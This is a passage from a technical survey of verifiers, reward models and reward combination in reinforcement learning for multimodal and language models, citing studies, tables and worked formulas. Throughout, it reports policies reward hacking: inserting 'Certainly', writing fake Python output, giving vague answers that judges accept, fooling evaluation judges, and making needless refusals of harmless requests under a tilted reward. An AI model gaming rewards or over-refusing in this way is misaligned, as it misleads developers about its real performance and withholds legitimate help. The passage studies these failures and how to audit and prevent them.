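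More accurate reward models tended to train better policies in these experiments. On a benchmark of 2,831 graded attempts, RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 grades on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. In the simulated tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained was 0.83. In mathematics, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that their more accurate verifier was easier to exploit. One possible reason for the difference is that a robot arm has fewer ways to earn an undeserved reward than a model that writes text, which can add any phrase that raises its score.

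The best evidence on hand-written rewards comes from *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which learns rewards from a vision-language model's preferences. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with human-engineered reward functions on several tasks, though not all. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared rewards written as code, direct queries to a language model and reward models trained on AI preferences. The trained reward models were the most effective, but they were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behavior. Hand-written code does worse here than in mathematics because it has to measure a physical outcome instead of just comparing two numbers.

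### The case for using a rule whenever one exists

Many developers use a program to check answers whenever possible. The argument for doing so assumes that rules judge more accurately than models, that policies exploit models more easily than programs, and that a correct final answer is what the developer wants. All three assumptions hold for counting the cars in a photograph, but each fails for some tasks that a program can check.

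#### Rules judge more accurately

In mathematics, the answers a rule accepts are almost always right, but the rules that Huang and colleagues tested also rejected about one correct answer in seven. When they had a language model recheck the rejected answers, recall rose by about 3 points and precision stayed above 98%. Combining the two could also outperform the language model alone, because small models sometimes overthink easy cases that a rule gets right.

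Several text-only experiments show how much the missed answers reduce the gains from training. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a rule stopped improving on MMLU-Pro, a test of many subjects, at about 58% after 60 steps. With a model as verifier, it reached about 60% by step 120 and was still improving. The developers of the language model Step 3.5 Flash ran a similar test on an internal model for 450 steps. On science and mathematics questions, model-based verifiers beat the symbolic checker Math-Verify by 2.0% on average. The developers also instructed their verifier to fail any response with a faulty reasoning step, so better answer matching may not fully explain the difference.

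*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model verifier matters most when answers are hard to check, and much less on a dataset of mostly competition problems with numerical answers.

The best argument for rules is that two points is a modest gain for the extra compute of running a second model, and that developers can get some of it by fixing how the rule handles spaces, units and notation. This argument works well for numbers, letters and boxes, but badly for answers in ordinary language, because no list of fixes covers every correct wording.

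#### Policies exploit models more easily

*VerIF* (2025), a text-only study of instruction following, offers a fairly direct test. Code checks hard constraints, such as a word limit, and a language model checks soft ones, such as tone. When the language model checked everything, the reward rose faster and higher than with code alone, but the trained policy was worse than when code and the language model were combined. The researchers suspect that the language model was easier to fit or hack. The results are consistent with hacking, but the study did not show that it happened.

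The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the clearest failure of a model-based reward. Under the developers' initial recipe, the policy's rating on held-out comparisons peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model.

But models can exploit rules too, as VLM-R1's duplicate boxes showed, and rules that search for keywords are also vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues point out in *OmniVerifier-M1* that even a plain correctness check is weak when the answer is only yes or no. Checking against a stored box is safer because a model is unlikely to match the box by chance.

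Developers can also make models harder to exploit. Beam's final recipe used a judge to compare each response with a fixed alternative on nine attributes, then subtracted a penalty for length. The policy's rating rose throughout training. The comparisons predicted a 56.5% win rate for Beam against a rival model, GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. That agreement is good evidence that the policy had improved and not merely learned to exploit the judge. Still, the developers needed three attempts, whereas fixing VLM-R1's reward took one extra factor in a formula. A defender of rules can fairly say that a program's flaws are easier to find because anyone can read the code.

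#### A correct final answer is what the developer wants

This is true for reading the total on an invoice, but only partly true for most other uses of a multimodal model. In the BaseReward experiment, exact match raised mathematics scores by 1.3 points and lowered LLaVA-Wild scores by 2.0.

Models can also reach correct answers through bad reasoning, a problem that *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes in multimodal models. *AutoRubric* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a judge that scores the reasoning against a rubric.

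Ye and colleagues found that long training on real images, when it also updates the vision encoder, can weaken a model's ability to locate and read objects without lowering its benchmark scores. They call this "grounding corrosion", and a developer who tracked only the rate of correct answers would not notice it.

The strongest reply is that the questions may be at fault. In Ye and colleagues' object-finding experiment, the reward stayed the same and the gain depended on whether the task required the image. When the task did, the policy also improved on kinds of questions it had never trained on. On this view, a developer unhappy with what a rule teaches should first write prompts on which only the desired skill leads to the right answer. Such prompts can be written for finding and counting objects, but not for captions or conversation, which have no answer to check. In Yin and colleagues'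 experiment, the runs with only a verifier stayed far behind in conversation whichever prompts they used.

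## What happens when the model is trained hard against a flawed reward

Rules, reward models and judges all accept some bad responses, and training can make such responses more common. To detect this, developers need to measure not only the reward but also how well the responses meet the true objective, which is what the developers actually want. For the street photograph, the reward might be a judge's YES and the true objective a correct count of the cars. In the clearest cases of reward hacking, the reward rises while performance on the true objective falls.

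Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens with a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses it accepts, and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then

reward = p, and correctness = p × (1 − q)

Suppose the reward accepts half of the model's responses (p = 0.5) and a fifth of those are wrong (q = 0.2). If it rejects no correct responses, 40% of all responses are correct. Raising p by one point while q stays the same raises correctness by 0.8 points. If q also rises by 1.6 points, the gain disappears, and a larger rise makes the model worse. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.56, only 35% of responses are correct, although the average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

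This process can reinforce itself because accepted errors influence the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. As they become more common, the pressure toward them tends to grow. Moya and colleagues identify a second cause: the change that makes correct responses more probable than rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more. For example, a policy might learn to sound certain faster than it learns to count.

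### Errors the policy can repeat

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of verifier error. A random error occurs with a probability that depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or response, such as a particular word, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

To compare the effects of different verifier errors, the researchers used text-only sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the right answer. They added one chosen error at a time to the verifier and trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, for up to 500 steps.

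| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random reversal of 20% or 50% of verdicts on correct or on wrong answers | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects every response in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
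| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

Wrongful rejections did limited damage because the models found ways around them. When the verifier rejected English, one model switched to Chinese. Wrongful acceptances did more harm. With the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every response earned the reward by about step 50, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

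The two keywords had different effects because the policy behaved differently with each. It put "Certainly" at the start of its response and then calculated much as before, but with "python" it wrote imitation code and invented the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing a given phrase would receive under a perfect verifier. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a stall if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did harm.

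The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these results. When the researchers made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models were worse. The one-sided tolerance probably taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### A reward that favored refusal

Evidence from models that take images comes mainly from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. In its main task, the model receives an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters on example responses, then trained them using GRPO with one of three rewards.

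The "outcome-only" reward checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase and compares that with the request's risk label. For a risky request, refusing scores +3 and answering scores −3. For a harmless one, refusing scores −1.5 and answering scores +1.5. The reward never checks whether an answer is correct, unlike the rewards for correct final answers that most developers use.

These reward values favor refusal when the policy is unsure. If the policy assigns probability x to a request being risky, refusing has an expected reward of 3x − 1.5(1 − x), and answering has the negative of that. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward once x exceeds one third. In the training set, 234 of 649 requests (36%) were risky, so a policy that ignored the images and refused every request would earn more than one that always answered. A deduction of 0.01 per word favors refusal further, since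 refusals are short.

The "answer-aware" reward keeps a weaker version of these terms and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer:

keyword score = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

A response with a quarter of the reference's words gets 1.5 points, while a stock refusal of a harmless request gets very little. The "evidence-aware" reward also adds points for naming things on a stored list of the image's contents and deducts points for words that are in neither that list nor the reference.

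For evaluation, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each response was reward hacking, given the image, request, risk label and reference answer. It was told to count needless refusals, generic answers and stock phrases as hacking. The hacking rate is the share of responses it marked as hacking.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
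| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and taking the answer into account helped at every size. The outcome-only column comes from a reward that the researchers deliberately tilted toward refusal, so the improvement over it doesn't show how much refinement would improve an ordinary answer check.

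The judge also scored each response from 0 to 10 against the same model's response from before reinforcement learning. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses got worse. With the answer-aware reward, the 2B model's responses improved by 0.21 points on average, but 40.0% of them got worse.

Adding borderline requests to both the training and the test data raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware one. Some of the increase may come from a harder test.

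#### Did training create the failures?

A bad response can come from a weakness the model already had before reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore define a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate on only the test items where the trained model earned a higher reward than the original model.

Suppose 40 of 100 responses hack the reward, and the reward rose on 50 items, including 25 with hacking responses. The overall hacking rate is 40%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, so hacking is more common where the reward rose. The study found this pattern in several settings, including the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

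The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning created failures, but the measure doesn't quite establish that because it doesn't account for whether the original response to the same item was also reward hacking. If both models refused a harmless request and the trained one used fewer words, the length term would raise its reward and the item would count as a new failure. A stricter measure would include only items where the original response was acceptable. The pairwise scores are better evidence of new damage, since they compare the two responses directly.

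#### Checking the visual evidence

The keyword check of visual evidence raised the hacking rate at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. A policy can earn this reward by naming objects without using them to answer. The check can also penalize good descriptions. If the list for the street photograph has "cars" but not "vehicles", the check counts "vehicles" as a hallucination. The effect is small, as 2.2 points is only about seven responses on the 320-item test set, but the increase at every size makes pure chance less likely.

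In another experiment, the researchers added a judge to decide whether the claims in a response were grounded in the image, which lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only with a reliable verifier. This is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled because they tested the keyword check on safety requests and the judge on questions about charts, where hacking was much rarer to begin with.

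Qwen3-VL-235B was both the chart judge and the model that measured the hacking rate, so part of the improvement may only reflect its preferences. A fair test would apply both checks to the same task and have people or an unrelated model grade the results.

#### The training algorithm

The researchers also tried a reward designed to be hacked, which gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses. Hacking rates ended at 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm.

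The difference probably comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which limits the effect of one extreme score. If one response in a group of eight earns +5 and the others −1, its GRPO advantage is about 2.65, and would be the same if the reward were +500. RLOO subtracts the average of the other responses and doesn't divide, so the +5 response has an advantage of 6. A third algorithm, DAPO, went from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B, so the ranking depends on model size.

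### One weak verifier among several

Developers often train one model on many kinds of task, each with its own verifier. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, shows how a fault in one verifier can affect the other tasks. In one run, the developers carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics but not the ones for other questions about single and multiple images.

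On the other single-image questions, the policy raised its reward without becoming more accurate. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that the verifier repeatedly rewarded by mistake. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores on science-related benchmarks such as MMMU and MathVista fell sharply, even though the science verifier was sound. All the tasks update the same parameters, so a bad verifier in one task can hurt performance on another.

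The GLM developers blame the multi-image verifier for the collapse and say that any weak verifier can make the whole run collapse. Their example doesn't isolate the cause, because two verifiers were weak at once. They also recommend training without the KL penalty, and a run that keeps the penalty might be less likely to collapse.

In a pilot experiment, the policy found such a shortcut after more than 500 training iterations. It began to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some judges accepted. This phrase does not contradict the reference answer for the street photograph with seven cars, so a judge that checks only for contradictions has no reason to reject it. The phrase also fits nearly any small count, whatever the image shows. The policy answered a question about relativity in a similar way, with "a velocity very close to the speed of light".

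The developers then required the model to mark its final answer and compared only that part with the reference. This keeps the surrounding text from misleading the judge, but the model can still put the phrase inside the markers. When the answer is a count, checking that the marked text is a single number would prevent that.

### Evidence that training tolerates errors

#### Cheap judges

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a far more optimistic conclusion from text-only medical, financial and legal questions. Each question has a rubric with weighted criteria, and a language model judges which criteria a response meets. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 judges and had three stronger models grade the results. They measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed with those of the stronger models using F1, which runs from 0 to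 1.

| Judge in training | F1 | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

These scores are for the hard medical questions. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three stronger models. Across all domains, policies trained with Gemma as the judge scored on average only 0.01 below those trained with the best judge.

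The title overstates these results. The best inexpensive judges were also fairly accurate, so their success provides little evidence about training with a bad judge. When the judge was bad, training sometimes failed. With LFM2 24B as judge, the 1.7B policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one. With Qwen3 8B as judge, every policy scored lower after training than before, although that judge's F1 was as high as Gemma 4 26B's. The researchers could not find the cause.

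Plesner and colleagues didn't test for reward hacking, but some of their results could be consistent with it. On the financial and legal questions, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, whichever judge they used. Longer answers may be better because they cover more criteria, or the judges may reward length itself.

#### Random errors

Experiments that reverse rewards at random give more direct evidence that models can tolerate wrong rewards. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions, so tolerance depends on the model.

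When reward errors are random, the index J (1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate) broadly predicts how training goes. The policy learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing at J = 0, and gets worse when J is negative. In a programming experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

#### Rewards with no information

Even a reward with no information can raise a benchmark score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

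Random rewards favor no answer over another, so their effects should roughly cancel. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update. With a limit of 20%, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it rises from 0.02 to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit therefore holds back rare wording more than common wording and strengthens what the model already tends to do. This model already tended to reason in code, which correlates with correct answers.

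Another possible explanation is data contamination, in which the model may have seen the test problems in earlier training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the same Qwen model received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, trained unstably with random ones, and collapsed rapidly with reversed ones.

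Contamination may not fully explain the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards using training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and links the effect to a change in how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, an open model, on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt can bring out useful behavior.

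The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports a meaningless prompt that improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the baselines reported in a list of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. Much of the gain may therefore be ability that the first measurement missed. It is poor evidence that a random reward could teach a model something new, especially since Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

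#### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and prove that some errors speed up learning. In their simplest model, the tendency to give a response grows at the rate

growth = probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a policy gives a correct response 1% of the time, a half-correct one 30% of the time, and a worthless one otherwise. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.16. The half-correct response grows at 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102 and the correct one at 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.008, so the policy moves first toward the half-correct response and may stay there long. If the reward wrongly gives half-correct responses 0, the average falls to 0.01, and only the correct response grows.

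The researchers tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model whose responses had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. They compared a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met with a stricter reward of 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy trained with partial credit could end up learning only that one, while the stricter reward taught both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

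Shang and colleagues found exceptions in which partial credit worked better despite a large gap in difficulty. Their proof also assumes a single prompt and exact updates, so it identifies a risk but doesn't show how common it is. The theory explains why wrongly giving a mediocre response a reward of 0 can be harmless, while giving a bad one a high reward is dangerous.

### Why the findings differ

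The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they test different errors. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors in the reward, but it can learn a refusal sentence or a vague number that the reward wrongly favors, and then use the same words on thousands of prompts. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

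The harm also depends on what the rewarded behavior replaces. A judge that overvalues a polite opening may waste some of the training signal, but the rest of the response can still be right, whereas a needless refusal replaces the whole answer. The difference between "Certainly" and "python" in the arithmetic experiment is consistent with this.

The policy also has to come across the shortcut. Refusals were easy to find in the safety study because about 12% of the examples in the earlier training stage paired a risky request with a refusal. GLM's vague number appeared only after more than 500 iterations. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their policies after about 50 or 100 steps, too early to rule out hacking in a longer run. These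 numbers are only roughly comparable, because steps are not equivalent across studies.

Rubrics may also provide some protection. The rubrics in the cheap-judge study had 11 to 18 criteria per task on average, so a wrong verdict on one criterion changed the reward only a little. That protection fails if the same trick works on every criterion.

In the multimodal cases, the shortcut also barely depends on the image. A refusal or a vague number can stay the same from one photograph to the next, and so could the long lists of boxes in VLM-R1, which named every category in the prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes guessing from the text while bypassing the image as a primary pattern in multimodal models. A reward that scores a box by its overlap with a stored target is harder to exploit this way, because the right box changes with the image.

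None of this explains why Qwen3 8B failed as a judge despite its respectable agreement with the stronger models.

### What to monitor

A rising reward curve shows only that the verifier accepts more responses. Moya and colleagues prove that even the full training record, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, can't establish whether the accepted responses are right. Two versions of a task can have the same verifier even though all the accepted answers are right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training never uses this difference, so it produces the same record for both, and no program that relies on that record alone can tell the two versions apart.

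The proof doesn't apply to a person who reads a response and looks at the photograph, since that adds new information. Developers therefore need to audit the verifier regularly by having someone or something more reliable check a random sample of the responses it accepted. If 20 of 200 are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 points. If none of the 200 is wrong, the rate is probably below 1.5%.

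Several comparisons make such an audit more useful:

- **Reward against true accuracy.** A growing gap between the two over successive checkpoints is the most direct sign of hacking.
- **Items on which the reward rose.** If bad responses are more common there than elsewhere, the reward is favoring them. Checking the original model's responses too shows which failures are new.
- **Responses that got worse.** The safety study shows that many can decline while the average improves.
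- **Separate results for each task.** In the GLM run, trouble with general image questions came with a decline in science.

Audits should also include rejected responses, because the rate of wrongful rejections can change during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run, and keeping the best checkpoint as well as the last.

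Some warning signs are easy to track at every training step, such as response length, the share of refusals, and the share of responses that begin with the same words. These signs alone can't establish reward hacking, as the increase in answer length in the cheap-judge study shows, but a sudden change in one of them is a good reason to run an audit early.

For multimodal models, developers can also change the image and keep the question the same. If the right answer changes but the policy's response doesn't, the policy isn't using the image. Developers can test the verifier separately by pairing the original response with the wrong image and reference answer. A phrase that still earns the reward across many unrelated images is probably a shortcut.

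Before training, developers can test the verifier for weaknesses by submitting empty answers, stock refusals and vague numbers. The GLM developers recommend such unit tests for every domain, but a verifier that passes them can still be fooled. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining a judge on known tricks prevented all eight collapses in one set of experiments, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

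The judge that supplied the reward should not also audit the trained model. Even a different model may share its weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used for evaluation. Audits therefore still need some human checks or questions with known answers.

If an audit finds reward hacking, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the verifier. They can also use the audit results in training. Moya and colleagues add a correction that makes the model less likely to produce confirmed errors and more likely to produce responses confirmed as correct. In their language-model experiment, this correction reversed a decline in correctness. It has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's rewards for errors.

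Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the stall, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted almost everything, so nearly all the useful signal came from the steps with the perfect one.

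## Combining several rewards into one number

Every source of reward makes mistakes, so developers often use several at once. A rule might check the final answer while a judge grades the explanation and another rule checks the format. GRPO still needs one number for each response, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum:

R = Σ w_k × r_k

Each r_k is the score from one component, and w_k is the weight the developers give it. In many groups, giving correctness a weight of 1 and a judge's grade a weight of 0.1 doesn't make correctness count ten times as much.

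### Why the written weight is not the real one

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a component that gives every response in the group the same score cancels out. It then divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the remaining differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small they were. For example, four responses might all count the cars in the street photograph, with a judge grading their explanations 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7.

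| Correctness (weight 1) | Judge's weight | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99, −1.01 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | +1.09, +0.91, −0.91, −1.09 |

When all four answers are correct, the judge's scores alone determine the update, and their weight makes no difference. When two of the four are wrong, judge scores with a weight of 0.1 change the advantages by only about 1%.

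A component's influence in a group is roughly its weight times the standard deviation of its scores in that group. For correctness, that standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers in the group are right and 0 when all of them are. As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, so the judge's score has more influence on training even though its weight stays the same. The same happens on prompts so hard that every answer is wrong.

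The choice of weights can also make a wrong response score higher than a correct one. With weights of 0.4 for correctness and 0.6 for the judge's grade, a correct response that the judge grades 0.2 scores 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52, while a wrong response graded 0.9 scores 0.54. If both components run from 0 to 1, giving correctness the larger weight prevents this.

Even then, a wrong response can score above the group's average. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for the judge's grade, and the judge gives one correct response 0.2 and three wrong ones 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training reinforces the wrong response graded 0.9.

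MM-Eureka weights accuracy at 1 and format at 0.5, so every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. It also filters out groups in which the responses are all correct or all wrong, where only the format reward could separate them. This filter suits a format reward, but if a good judge supplied the second reward instead, the filter would discard its useful rankings of the responses in those groups.

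### Rescaling and normalizing separately

The simplest remedy is to put all the scores on the same scale before adding them. Otherwise a gap of several points between two reward-model scores could outweigh a rule's 0 or 1. The sigmoid function prevents that, but it flattens differences between very high scores. Another option is to map the lowest score in each group to 0 and the highest to 1, but this stretches the gap between 0.80 and 0.81 to the full range even when the difference is noise.

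Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, go further and normalize each reward separately. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, first computes an advantage for each component by GRPO's formula. It then multiplies these advantages by their weights and adds them up. Finally, it normalizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable however many components there are.

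GDPO is designed to preserve differences that GRPO erases. Suppose there are two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on correctness and on format. If one response passes both checks and the other passes neither, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the better response passes only one check. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second.

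GDPO also makes the written weight take effect in the group where all four answers are correct. The judge's normalized advantages are still +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, but GDPO multiplies them by 0.1. Other prompts in the batch have larger advantages from correctness, so the batch step doesn't scale these back up to full size.

Normalizing each reward separately doesn't recover every difference that is lost when rewards are summed. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The sums are all 1, so GRPO gives all three responses zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

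The method can also make the ordering worse, because it ignores how large a difference was. With the same weights, 0.4 for correctness and 0.6 for the judge's grade, a correct response graded 0.80 scores 0.88 under the plain sum, and a wrong one graded 0.81 scores 0.49. GDPO turns the 0.01 difference in grades into −1 for the correct response and +1 for the wrong one, so the correct response gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the wrong one gets +0.2.

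The experiments were text-only. On a tool-calling task, averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Keeping the plain sum but skipping the division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct formatting. One possible reason is that correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. When responses are equally correct, the division enlarges small differences in format.

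Developers have also begun to use GDPO for images. *APE* (2026), which trains models to rewrite prompts for image generation and editing, uses it when a vision-language model scores several test points.

### Gates

A gate pays out one reward only if another is high enough. The simplest version multiplies the judge's grade by correctness:

R = correctness × (0.4 + 0.6 × judge)

The wrong response graded 0.9 now gets 0, and the correct one graded 0.2 still gets 0.52. The judge's grade affects the reward only when the response is correct.

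Liu and colleagues tested two rewards on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to learn, so the policy maximized it first, at the expense of correctness. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and responses clearly got longer only at 0.25. They then tested a gate that gave the length reward only for correct answers.

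| Length reward | Training method | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both methods, and only the gated GDPO run beat the original model. The gate also led to more long responses, but it made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable.

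In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, the clearest test of a gate on a judge, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained text models on questions about agriculture, law and medicine. A correct answer earned 6 points and good formatting up to 0.75. A 7-billion-parameter judge checked the reasoning against yes-or-no criteria written for each question. The reasoning earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of criteria it met, but only if the answer was correct. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with parts of this reward removed.

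| Reward | Agriculture | Law | Medicine | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 62.8 | 43.3 | 78.5 | 65.2 |
| No gate | 53.4 | 35.1 | 72.2 | 53.9 |
| No judge | 61.6 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 42.4 |
| No reward for the answer | 43.5 | 36.9 | 66.9 | 56.7 |

On all three specialist tests, training with an ungated judge gave worse results than training with no judge, even though a correct answer was worth 6 points and the judge's score at most 1, so every correct response still outscored every wrong one. The harm probably came from groups in which every answer was wrong. In those groups the answer reward dropped out, so the judge's score could shape the update despite its small weight. The policy learned to write long responses that met more criteria. Without any reward for the answer, responses grew until training ran out of memory after about 500 steps.

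Gates have drawbacks too. If all the responses fail, the gated reward gives no signal. Errors in a gate also affect the rewards it controls. For example, when a rule rejects a correct answer because of its notation, the response loses the points for its reasoning as well. With a gate on correctness, the judge's scores still determine which responses are favored when every answer in a group is correct, so developers still need a judge that is hard to exploit.

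### A gate on perception

A gate can also depend on whether the policy has read the image correctly. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary GRPO reduced a model's reasoning errors on a visual mathematics test but left its perception errors almost unchanged. Their method, PEARL, adds a checklist of simple questions about each image. GPT-4.1 writes the questions from the original problem and its answer, and a rule can check the replies.

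For each problem, the policy first answers the checklist five times, and PEARL averages the scores. If the average is 0, PEARL skips the problem's reasoning stage. Otherwise the policy writes five solutions, and PEARL multiplies their advantages by the checklist average or by 0.5, whichever is lower. For example, an average of 0.3 reduces an advantage of +1 to +0.3. The checklist answers also produce their own update, with a weight of 0.1.

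Because the multiplier never exceeds 0.5, this scaling can only shrink updates, some more than others, although the researchers describe it as amplifying well-grounded reasoning. The gate also applies the same multiplier to all five solutions to a problem, and the checklist answers are separate from those solutions, so PEARL can't single out a solution based on a misreading of the diagram.

The researchers added the parts one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores over six tests of visual mathematics and logic.

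| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| With the checklist reward | 45.8 |
| With looser filtering of groups and no KL penalty | 46.7 |
| With the gate and scaling | 47.9 |

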